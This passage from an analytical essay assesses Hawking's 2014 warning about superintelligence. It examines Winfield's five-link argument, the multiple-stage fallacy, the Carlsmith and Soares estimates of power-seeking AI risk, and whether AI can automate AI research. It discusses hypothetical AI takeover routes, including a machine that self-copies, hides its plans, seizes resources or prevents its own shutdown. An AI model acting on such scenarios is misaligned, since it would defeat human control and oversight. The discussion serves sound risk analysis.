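The estimate covers only one of the three routes Winfield names. The others are designing an AI and reverse-engineering the brain. He also admits that his assumption about brain-like complexity is almost certainly unsafe. AI companies have since made their progress by training neural networks, which the estimate doesn't cover.

On the second link, Winfield says that an AI as capable as most humans would not be able to redesign itself. It would need all the knowledge of the team that built it, plus insights that the team had missed. He thinks this is possible but very unlikely. This requirement is reasonable for one machine working alone on its own design, but it is too strong for the version of the argument in which a large workforce of AI systems builds the next model. Human researchers already improve neural networks without fully understanding how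 they work, and AI systems might do the same.

Winfield argues against the third link that each increase in intelligence would probably be harder to achieve than the last, which would act as a brake. This is his most important objection because it denies the premise that Good left unstated and Chalmers called crucial. But Winfield offers it as the more logical supposition, without data, and the growing difficulty may slow the process without stopping it.

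The chapter contains no argument against the last two links. Winfield came closest to one in a 2017 remark to euRobotics. He accepted that future robots could be smarter and more autonomous than humans, but said they would still be machines "designed by humans, for humans", and so there was no real risk of their getting out of control. Designers' intentions are a poor guarantee, however, since plenty of ordinary software does things its designers never wanted. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of sceptics' objections, lists as very common the claim that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off. If that is right, the chain breaks at the last link however intelligent the machine becomes. Everyone's safety would depend on this claim if the first four links held, so it needs a proper argument.

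### What other experts denied

Four days after Hawking's BBC interview, the news agency AFP published Ingham and Mollard's survey of expert opinion. The critics they interviewed all thought that full AI was remote or that the warning was exaggerated, but they objected to different parts of the warning.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and moral philosopher in Paris, called the warning "over the top". He said no evidence or data supported the idea of technology that would develop separately from humans. His objection applies to the second and third links, where the machine takes over its own improvement. He was right about the evidence in 2014, when Hawking had an argument from Good but no measurements. The lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt the word *would* in Hawking's answer to the BBC, but a weaker reason to think the process improbable, because nobody had yet built a machine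 on which to test it.

Mathieu Lafourcade, who worked on AI and language at the University of Montpellier, found Hawking "a little apocalyptic". He said that machines already did some things better than people, such as playing chess, but that this didn't make them more intelligent. In effect, he denied that such successes show that the first link is close. Winfield makes the same point at greater length. He argues that civilisation has survived chess programs that beat everyone and translation programs that beat most people because each is good at only one thing.

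People who took Hawking's side mostly agreed that chess programs were harmless. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, attributed part of the dispute to the word "AI", which can mean anything from speech recognition to a machine with the full range of human abilities. MIRI said it was worried about the general kind, not about AI as a whole. The two sides disagreed about whether work on narrow programs was leading towards general ones, and how soon.

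Tony Cohn, the professor of automated reasoning at Leeds who had pointed to robots' lack of common sense, also addressed the timing. He expected full AI to take many decades at the current rate of progress, certainly longer than his own lifetime. This too concerns the first link, but it only forecasts a delay, and the link doesn't depend on when full AI arrives. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. They strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person to arrive this century, but thought it very difficult to say when. Cohn's "many decades" fits that answer quite well. He and the surveyed scientists may have disagreed about very little except whether such a distant danger was worth discussing.

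AFP also quoted the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, who had written that people had been predicting AI within 15 to 25 years since 1956 and that none of these predictions had come true. These failures are a reason to distrust anyone who names a date but, like Good's own missed date, they don't weaken the conditional claim.

Allan Tucker, a senior lecturer in computer science at Brunel University, thought the biggest barrier was that machines lack the motive to survive that evolution built into humans. He considered this motive key to AI and very difficult to implement. He presented this as an objection to the first link, but it would be stronger against the last two, since a machine indifferent to its own survival would have no motive of its own to resist being switched off. *AI Risk Skepticism* records a similar objection, that nobody has any reason to give AI systems such drives. But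 Winfield's fourth link allows for accidents. A machine with no wish to live might still consume resources harmfully while pursuing a goal that people had given it.

Another writer replied that AI would become very capable but would not leave people behind. In an essay that the World Economic Forum (2015) published in January, the writer argued that humans will always use improved AI to improve themselves, so a hostile AI would have to outwit humans together with all the loyal AI at their command. As evidence, the writer said that the best chess players were teams of humans and computers.

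This objection to the fifth link is sensible as long as the humans contribute something. Chess is a risky example because programs may improve until a human partner adds nothing. The contest would then be between a hostile AI and a loyal one, and it would matter which is more capable and whether the loyal one really is loyal.

### Those who thought the warning worth hearing

Bostrom agreed with the critics about the technology of 2014, saying that drones, driverless cars, factory robots and automated surveillance were still clearly in human hands. But he disagreed with them about what might follow, telling AFP that he expected "significant existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, in the transition to machines more intelligent than people.

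Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at the University of Lausanne, said she was pleased that someone from the hard sciences had spoken out, because she had been saying the same for years. But her worry was different from Hawking's. She predicted that as machines outperformed people, people would eventually hand them responsibility for human life, "one step at a time". This would not require a machine to understand or redesign itself, so her prediction could come true even if Winfield's second and third links both failed.

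Imperial College London's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking* introduced Shanahan, an AI researcher at the college, as one of many academics with a less pessimistic outlook. This is a modest disagreement, since a person can be less pessimistic than Hawking and still give every step towards the danger a moderate probability. Shanahan later gave an interview on behalf of a new research centre on the future of intelligence, set up to study the opportunities and challenges of AI. In its report of the interview, Imperial described human-level AI as something that "at present can only be dreamed of" and AI in general as potentially epoch-making.

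A separate objection concerned the expertise of famous people such as Hawking. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced how warnings by prominent intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs shaped the view of AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, and called their knowledge of AI questionable. That is a fair reason not to believe the warning on Hawking's authority, but it doesn't weaken the argument itself, which Good had worked out long before and Russell, a computer scientist, had publicly endorsed in May 2014.

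### Privileging the hypothesis

In his September column, Winfield accused believers of treating a possibility as important because they had imagined it in detail, though nobody had given any reason to expect it. He asked his readers to imagine someone telling them that people might invent faster-than-light travel in the next hundred years, then describing all the nightmares that could follow from its misuse. By the end, he said, they would probably want to stop all research on the subject and would have forgotten about climate change.

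The name for this mistake comes from Yudkowsky, one of the main advocates of the intelligence explosion. In *Privileging The Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky and Nesov define it as singling out a hypothesis for attention without already having enough evidence to justify doing so. In their example, the police have almost no clues about a murder in a city of a million people, and a detective proposes that they consider one particular resident. The man could be guilty, but so could anyone else in the city.

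Suppose that each clue halves the list of suspects. It takes 17 clues to cut a million suspects to about eight, and only three more to cut eight to one. The detective has therefore skipped most of the work, because most of the evidence needed to convict someone is needed just to make him a serious suspect.

The charge is fair when a hypothesis has many equally supported rivals and its defenders can say only that nobody has ruled it out. It applies less well to the intelligence explosion than to the murder suspect, because once AI systems do the research on AI, progress will either speed up, keep its pace or slow down. These three broad possibilities aren't necessarily equally likely, but there are few enough that it is reasonable to examine them all.

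The objection applies more strongly to detailed stories of disaster. A superintelligent machine might do many different things, and a story in which it seizes particular resources and defeats a particular off switch describes only one of them. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, grants that critics are right to object to scenarios with so many specific details. But he answers that several separate paths could lead to a catastrophe, and any one of them would be enough.

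The comparison with faster-than-light travel is weak for human-level AI. Human brains show that matter can be intelligent, whereas nothing is known to travel faster than light. Winfield replies in his chapter that the gap between today's narrow programs and general AI may still be wider than the gap to faster-than-light travel, because there is no theory of general intelligence, while physicists have proposed several faster-than-light drives that are consistent with general relativity. But evolution produced intelligence without a theory, and Winfield himself finds artificial evolution attractive because it doesn't need one. His comparison works better for the third link, because no brain or machine has ever redesigned itself into a superintelligence.

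In 2014, believers in an intelligence explosion could point to the example of the brain, to a mechanism by which better designers might produce still better designers, and to many AI scientists who expected human-level machines within the century. That was enough to justify a few people studying the question, but not a confident forecast that an explosion would happen. By 2026, AI was doing a large share of the coding at AI companies, which was direct evidence that AI can take part in its own development. The hypothesis may still be false, but nobody can now say that its defenders chose it arbitrarily.

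Winfield has held his position. In a debate at the British Academy, published as Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), he called an out-of-control superintelligence a fantasy. In June 2025 he told a science café in Swindon that AI itself posed no existential threat and that he feared human stupidity much more. He spoke instead about the energy that AI uses and the people who do traumatic work moderating online content for low pay. In 2014 he had complained partly that the singularity distracted people from such present or better-established dangers, and had named climate change and bioterrorism among them. It may well have displaced those dangers in the headlines, but it can hardly have drawn many researchers away, since Hawking and his co-authors were complaining that almost nobody studied the risks of AI.

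Even a small probability may justify some of that attention. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) borrows a rule from safety work in fields such as aviation: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By this rule, the lower figure from the chain, 3 per cent, is alarming. Few people would board an aircraft with a 3 per cent chance of crashing, and a 3 per cent chance of human extinction means an expected loss of about 240 million of the roughly eight billion people now alive. But the rule works only if there is some basis for the probability. Otherwise, as Winfield's example of faster-than-light travel shows, anyone could demand attention for an invented danger by making it more disastrous.

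Winfield still writes that people should be "cautious and prepared". He has also argued for considering whether robotics and AI research should need ethical approval, as research on human subjects does.

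## When multiplying the probabilities of steps gives the wrong answer

Readers of Winfield's five ifs may be inclined to multiply their probabilities, and doing so is mathematically sound. An outcome that requires several events can't be more probable than any one of them, but people easily forget this when a story is vivid.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with a description of a woman called Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option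 can't be more probable than the first. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

The two psychologists tried several ways to eliminate the mistake. Students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, so another 119 students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale. Even then, 82 per cent gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When the simpler statement read that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57 per cent made the mistake. When students had to choose which statement to bet on, 56 per cent did. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the share fell to 36 per cent. Practising physicians made the same mistake in their own field. When they ranked the symptoms a patient might have, on average 91 per cent rated an unusual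 symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

People seem to judge such statements by how well they fit the person or the patient, and adding a detail can improve the fit while making the statement less probable. A story in which an AI causes a disaster by copying itself to other computers, earning money online and hiding its plans may be more convincing than the bare claim that AI will cause a disaster, but it is less probable. Writing out the steps is a good defence against such stories.

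The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is always true. Forecasters go wrong when they put the wrong numbers into it, or when they apply it to an outcome that doesn't need all the steps.

### Later steps in a world where the earlier ones happened

Suppose a stranger offers to play four chess masters in a row. An onlooker might give her a 10 per cent chance in each game, and so one chance in 10,000 of winning all four. But if she wins the first three, she is almost certainly a very strong player, and her chance of winning the fourth is far above 10 per cent. The onlooker's mistake was to use the same estimate of her strength for every game.

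All four games depend on the stranger's strength, and a shared cause like this can matter a lot. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in an easy world, where each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening, or a hard world, where each has a 10 per cent chance. We don't know which world we live in, so each step considered separately has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the five chances gives 3 per cent. The correct figure is about 30 per cent, because all five steps happen 59 per cent of the time in the easy world and almost never in the hard one, and the two worlds are equally likely.

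Multiplication gives the right answer here too, if the forecaster updates after each step:

| Step | Probability if all earlier steps happened | Probability that the chain holds this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 89% | 37% |
| 4 | 90% | 33% |
| 5 | 90% | 30% |

The largest change comes after the first step. Once it has happened, there is a 90 per cent chance that this is the easy world, which raises the probability of the second step from 50 to 82 per cent. By the third step, there is little doubt that it is the easy one.

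Updating on an earlier step can also lower the probability of a later one. A burglar who breaks down the front door may have set off the alarm, which makes the safe harder to reach. Similarly, a dramatic advance in AI might worry governments enough that they stop the next one. A forecaster who ignored this connection would overestimate the probability that all the steps happen.

### Missing routes and extra steps

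Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps gives the probability of reaching an outcome by one route. If there are three independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. The outcome therefore has a probability of about 27 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent a forecaster would report after considering only one route.

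The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that believers can overstate a probability by combining many routes to an outcome as easily as sceptics can understate one by multiplying many steps. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But if each route really has a 2 per cent chance, and the forecaster wrote 10 because it seemed modest, the total should have been 18 per cent. The routes may also depend on the same thing. If they all succeed or fail together, the total chance is no higher than for a single route.

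The author chooses how many steps to list. Suppose an office worker has to be at her desk by nine, and a forecaster lists ten things she must do first, such as waking up, finding her keys and catching the train. Even if he gives each step a 95 per cent chance, multiplying them gives her only a 60 per cent chance of arriving on time, which would make her late two days in five. Her real chance at each step is more like 99.8 per cent, which makes her late about one day in fifty. Splitting an event into more steps does no harm if the probabilities rise to compensate, but few people will write 99.8 per cent for anything uncertain.

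### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky called these errors the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone commits it by splitting an outcome into many steps and underestimating the probability of each step given the earlier ones, which makes the outcome seem less likely than it is. His usual example, retold in the Alignment Forum's wiki article *multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver.

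In August 2015 Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive:

1. the initial free-for-all
2. heightened scrutiny
3. the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire
4. the winnowing of the field
5. the accumulation of delegates
6. the endgame

Silver gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of six stages, and so a chance of about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four. Silver's estimates implied a 25 per cent chance that Trump would survive the other two, while prediction markets implied 75 per cent.

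Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2 per cent was too low, since things with a 2 per cent chance do happen. The wiki article concedes this and objects mainly to the last two stages. If they had a combined chance of 75 per cent once Trump had passed the first four, correcting them alone raises the forecast from under 2 to almost 5 per cent. The earlier stages have the same problem, though, because a candidate who survives heightened scrutiny is probably more popular than he looked in August. With 50 per cent for the first stage and 75 for each of the others, the total is 12 per cent. (The markets in March also knew about the polls and the state of Trump's rivals, so their 75 per cent isn't exactly the number Silver should have written down in advance.)

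Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* identifies one link between the stages. By January 2016 Trump had lasted so long that the Republican Party's nomination rules worked in his favour, so surviving the early stages directly helped him in the later ones. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports.

Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should update do so too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen. He also warns that a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages. He calls the method "a doomed methodology" and concludes that nobody should use it at all.

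### How to tell a sound list of steps

This conclusion goes too far. If a long list of steps were enough to prove that a forecaster had committed the fallacy, people could use the label to dismiss any claim that too many things could go wrong with a plan, even when the claim is true.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defended an estimate that Yudkowsky had called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived. He replied that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier steps. He had also considered physical revival, as an alternative to simulating the brain on a computer, and given it less than a 0.1 per cent chance. He had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had been high enough, so he was not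 a motivated sceptic. But he admitted that an early version had included so many categories of "other" problems that these alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

Kaufman also pointed out that businesses multiply steps all the time and do fairly well. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 visitors to an online shop put something in their basket, 100 of those enter an address, and 80 of those pay. The shop multiplies 20, 50 and 80 per cent and expects 8 per cent of visitors to buy. These rates are already conditional, because the shop calculates each one using only the people who reached that step. A forecaster can't count a thousand attempts to build superintelligence, so they have to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and estimate the probability of the next one.

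A sound list of steps should pass four tests:

1. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the author explains how that changes it.
2. If one cause affects several steps, the author makes it a step of its own or works out the result separately for each possibility.
3. Every step is necessary, or the author adds the probability of getting there without it.
4. The answer stays roughly the same when the author merges or splits steps.

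No forecast about AI passes all four perfectly, but two detailed attempts show what the tests can find.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on such risks. His argument is about catastrophe and doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how having power would help them carry those plans out.

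Nate Soares of MIRI thought the result was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave his own rough probabilities for the same six premises. Each assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
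| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 69%** |

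In May 2022 Carlsmith revised his total to more than 10 per cent.

Soares suspected that the number of steps had produced Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent. A forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50 per cent, so six steps multiply to about 1.6 per cent and three to 12.5, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had partly anticipated this complaint and included a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again came to about 5. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion, because Carlsmith had tried to make the two versions agree. Soares was on guard against the bias, but it still showed up in his own estimates, which were 77 per cent with three premises and 69 with six.

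Soares and Carlsmith used the same six premises, so the number of premises can't explain why Soares's total is about thirteen times as high as Carlsmith's. The third and fifth premises alone account for a factor of more than five. The two men disagree mainly about how hard it is to build powerful AI that doesn't seek power, and about whether people could contain the damage once it had begun.

They also disagree about which outcome requires several conditions to hold together. Soares suggested that it might be survival, which would need at least twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Multiplying probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent for these gives humanity only a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, for example if time was short but the problem turned out to be easy. This is a good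 answer, and believers make the same objection to sceptics' chains, which they say leave out other routes to the outcome.

In the same exchange he defended long lists where the subject calls for them. Multiplying is certainly right for a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought the skill lies in dividing an argument "at the joints", where its parts really are separate. People divide this argument in different places. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers much the same material, but lists separately whether an AI knows that it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in use.

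Carlsmith acknowledged that his estimate was unstable. He regarded 5 per cent as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. When he used the lowest and highest values he found plausible for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, which is more informative than the single figure.

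In late 2026, the first two premises look much stronger than they did in 2021. AI systems plan and carry out long tasks, and AI companies use them for most of their own programming. It is still debatable whether any system has all the abilities that Carlsmith requires. If both premises were certain, his other four numbers would give 10 per cent instead of 5. He would probably change those numbers too, because he had allowed fifty years for safety research, and powerful systems that arrive early leave less time for it. The evidence on the third premise is mixed. The fourth has not come true, because no AI system has done anything close to a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Nobody could observe the events in the last two until it was too late.

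### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies a much longer chain of probabilities and reaches a much lower number. The paper calls AGI (artificial general intelligence) "transformative" if it can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less, which it takes to mean under $25 an hour. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They entered the paper in a contest whose judges put the probability between about 10 and 45 per cent.

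| Step, by 2043 | Probability if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one human | 16% |
| Engineers invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry massively increases the production of chips and power | 46% |
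| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew the standard objections. They admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they neither ignored parallel routes nor used unconditional probabilities. They assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world, which raised their estimate for one step. They also assumed that such a world would run a greater risk of war and strict regulation, which lowered their estimates for others. For instance, a country might attack if it saw a rival about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

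Their list handles shared causes less well. The first three steps all depend on how efficient learning software can become. The 16 per cent for the third step, cost, comes mainly from a comparison with the human brain, which they estimate performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They judged the hardware of 2023 to be about 100,000 times less efficient than a brain and expected it to improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years. An affordable AGI would therefore probably have to manage with far less computation than a brain. But if researchers had already invented AGI and taught it to learn faster than people, they would probably have found unusually efficient software. That should raise the probability of the third step, but the main reasons given for the 16 per cent don't take it into account.

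But raising that step to 60 per cent lifts the total only to 1.5 per cent. For the total to reach 10 per cent, the ten steps would have to average about 79 per cent. Merging steps is a better way to see whether the numbers are reasonable. Together, the estimates for the five possible derailments give a 38 per cent chance of avoiding them all. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are in effect claiming that something will probably push AGI past 2043 even if the technology and the factories are on course. They may be right, but this is a strong claim, and it is hard to notice when it is split into five estimates that mostly look optimistic.

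The paper estimates the probability of transformative AGI, which is not the same as an intelligence explosion. An AI that improves AI doesn't need a robot body, and at first it might be worth running even if it cost well over $25 an hour. Under the paper's definition, even a machine as intelligent as a human in every way would not count if it was too expensive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100, so they disagree with believers largely about the date.

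More than three years later, the software steps look more promising. AI's share of programming work is evidence for the first step, although programming is far from all human work. The second step is less clear. AI models are trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, but that doesn't show they could learn an unfamiliar job faster than a person.

The third step had the lowest probability, 16 per cent, but AI has since become much cheaper. Even the slowest fall in price that Chan and colleagues cite, 9-fold a year, is far faster than the hundredfold improvement in hardware over 15 years allowed for in the 2023 forecast. At their figure of 500,000 tokens for a working day of research, an AI worker costs less than $25 an hour if a million tokens cost less than $400, and AI companies generally charge far less. The 16 per cent therefore looks too low for work that today's systems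 can do, but the step is still uncertain because a system that could do all human work might need much more computation.

No robot on sale can do most manual work, and chip production is still growing far more slowly than a world run on AGI might need. None of the five derailments has stopped AI so far, but this is weak evidence because most of the period to 2043 is still to come. If the 30 per cent risk of a derailing war was spread evenly over that period, three years without such a war raise the chance of avoiding one from 70 to about 74 per cent.

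### The five links against Hawking

Winfield didn't assign numbers to the steps in his chain, so nobody can say that he underrated a particular one. But the four tests show how much his conclusion depends on his list of steps.

The probabilities of the later links change a great deal once the earlier ones have happened. The fifth link, for example, is that people fail to switch off a superintelligent machine that is already taking resources. Such a machine might foresee the attempt and prevent it. On the other hand, people who had watched AI reach human level would have had some warning and might have prepared better ways to stop it. Knowing that the earlier links have happened doesn't settle how likely the fifth is, but the estimate should be based on a superintelligent machine, and most people asked about switching off a harmful computer would think of the computers they know.

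The links also share causes. If AI research is the kind of work that machines do well, human-level AI is more likely, and so is its ability to improve its successors. If a machine pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want, it has a reason both to take resources and to avoid being switched off. So the chain falls roughly into two groups, one about ability and one about control. Suppose the first link in each group has a 50 per cent chance, and each of the others has an 80 per cent chance once the first link in its group holds. The product is 13 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for five links at 50 per cent each.

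Winfield's second link, full self-understanding, is not necessary, because an AI that does research might manage without it, as human researchers do. If that link was given a probability of 50 per cent, leaving it out doubles the result. The third link may not be necessary either, since people could reach superintelligence by steady engineering, without a machine that improves itself. And if people gradually hand over responsibility to machines, as Cerqui predicted, they could lose control without any superintelligence. Multiplying the five links therefore gives, at most, the probability of one kind of disaster, and the total for all kinds must be higher.

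Someone could describe the same danger in two steps: AI becomes superintelligent, and people fail to control it. At 50 per cent each, the result is 25 per cent. Five steps at 50 per cent give 3 per cent, and ten give 0.1 per cent. Every step gets the same cautious "maybe", so the final figure is low because the list is long. If the danger is improbable, a particular step must be weak. Winfield's best candidate is the rising difficulty of each gain in intelligence, which alone could prevent a runaway explosion if it rose fast enough.

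## Whether AI can do the work of AI researchers

Winfield's chain begins with an AI equivalent to a human, which several of Hawking's critics in 2014 thought was many decades away. Other critics argued that no computer would ever match a human mind. If they are right, and if an intelligence explosion requires a computer that does, the first step in the chain will never happen, however fast computers become.

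### Objections in principle

Bishop, an AI expert at Goldsmiths, University of London, responded to Hawking's BBC interview in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He argued that computers would never reproduce every human mental ability because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight.

Bishop's argument about understanding relies on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines himself in a room with a computer program written out as a set of instructions. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. The instructions tell him which Chinese symbols to pass back, and by following them he gives perfect answers without understanding the questions or the answers. A computer running the program does only what he did, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

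Philosophers still dispute this conclusion, and some reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese even if the man inside it doesn't. But the dispute matters little here, because the thought experiment assumes that the answers are perfect. If a program can hold a perfect conversation without understanding it, another program might design a better neural network without understanding that, and the network would work just as well. Bishop could answer that a lack of understanding shows up in mistakes. He mentions an experiment in which researchers made a neural network misclassify pictures by changing them in ways no person would notice. But that is a claim about performance, which tests can settle.

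Bishop calls his argument about consciousness Dancing with Pixies. A program running on a particular input passes through a fixed sequence of states. Over a limited time, he argues, anyone could match the changing states of a rock or a cup of tea to that sequence. If running the program were enough to produce consciousness, the rock and the tea would be conscious too. Bishop rejects this and concludes that no program is conscious. Even if he is right, a program could do research without being conscious.

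Mathematical insight is more relevant because it is an ability. Bishop takes this argument from the physicist Roger Penrose, who based it on a theorem of Kurt Gödel. The theorem holds that any consistent system of mechanical rules able to prove certain basic facts of arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, while a machine limited to the rules can't prove it, so their insight must be more than computation. The usual objection is that mathematicians can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody can simply see that for rules as complicated as a large computer program. Bishop leaves the details aside and acknowledges that the argument has many critics. Even if Penrose is right, AI researchers rarely need this kind of insight. They change how a model learns, train it, and check whether it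 has improved.

Bishop expects computers to keep getting better at particular tasks, but he thinks a human working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone. Even if he is right, an intelligence explosion could still happen. People might contribute one hour of valuable advice for every thousand hours of machine work, leaving AI to do almost all the research. Bishop still sees dangers in AI. In his shorter reply to Hawking, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he argues that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity without ever becoming more intelligent than people.

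In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016), a philosopher then at Oxford, answered both Musk and Hawking. He agreed that full AI could end the human race, but said the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He argued that every computer is a version of the *Turing machine*, a mathematical model of a device that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules. The model sets limits on what any computer can do. For example, no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. He added that a Turing machine has no understanding, consciousness or intuitions.

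These limits are real, but nobody has shown that AI researchers can do anything beyond them. No researcher can tell for every program whether it will stop, and improving a neural network doesn't require that ability. The limits have stayed the same since Turing described them, while computers have gone from doing arithmetic to writing programs. Most of what computers couldn't do in 2016 was therefore well within the limits.

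Floridi conceded that machines could outperform and replace people at a growing number of tasks. He attributed this to people adapting the world to machines, as when a car maker builds a factory around its robots. If he is right, AI research should be among the easier jobs to automate, because it already happens largely on computers, where a program can read the files, start the experiments and get the results.

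Bishop and Floridi both compare progress in AI to climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber gets nearer with every branch but will never arrive. This is their most useful objection because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. Floridi's evidence included a 2015 competition in which a judge told a program that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Language models now answer such questions easily, so AI has progressed much further than this example suggested it would. Whether it can progress far enough to do research is an empirical question.

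### From a human equivalent to a competent researcher

The first link in the argument has also become less demanding since 2014, because the workforce version needs only competent AI researchers. In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought sets the standard at a top human scientist. He thinks perhaps only a few dozen such people are behind the biggest innovations in AI today.

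A machine that equals people at everything can do AI research, so AI that can do AI research is at least as probable as human-equivalent AI. If someone sees a 20 per cent chance of human-equivalent AI by a certain date, and a further 30 per cent chance that AI will have mastered AI research but not everything else, then requiring only the ability to do AI research raises the probability of the link from 20 to 50 per cent. Winfield's points about bodies, upbringing and reading other people's intentions count much more against human-equivalent AI than against AI that can do AI research.

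Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital and many of its results are easy to measure. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's, have plenty of data about it, and would gain a large advantage over competitors by automating it.

"AI research" covers many kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. The categories run from deciding what to work on, through designing, building and running experiments, to analysing and communicating the results. A system could be excellent at building experiments but very bad at deciding what to work on. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers who expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas,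 and this expectation has held up well.

### Code

AI has advanced furthest in writing code. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. This shows that programmers trust AI with a great deal of work, but AI's share of the research, or even of the programming that matters, could be lower.

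Suppose a researcher writes 100 lines of code a day. She asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to write another 400 lines a day for tests and charts she never had time for. AI now writes 80 per cent of the code, although she writes as much as before. She may be getting more done, but the percentage doesn't measure how much more. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that Anthropic should state exactly how it measures AI's share of the code and what it includes.

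Someone still has to decide what the code should do and whether it is good enough. Reviewing code has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. The users came from many occupations, so the division of labour between AI researchers and Claude may differ.

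### Tasks and time horizons

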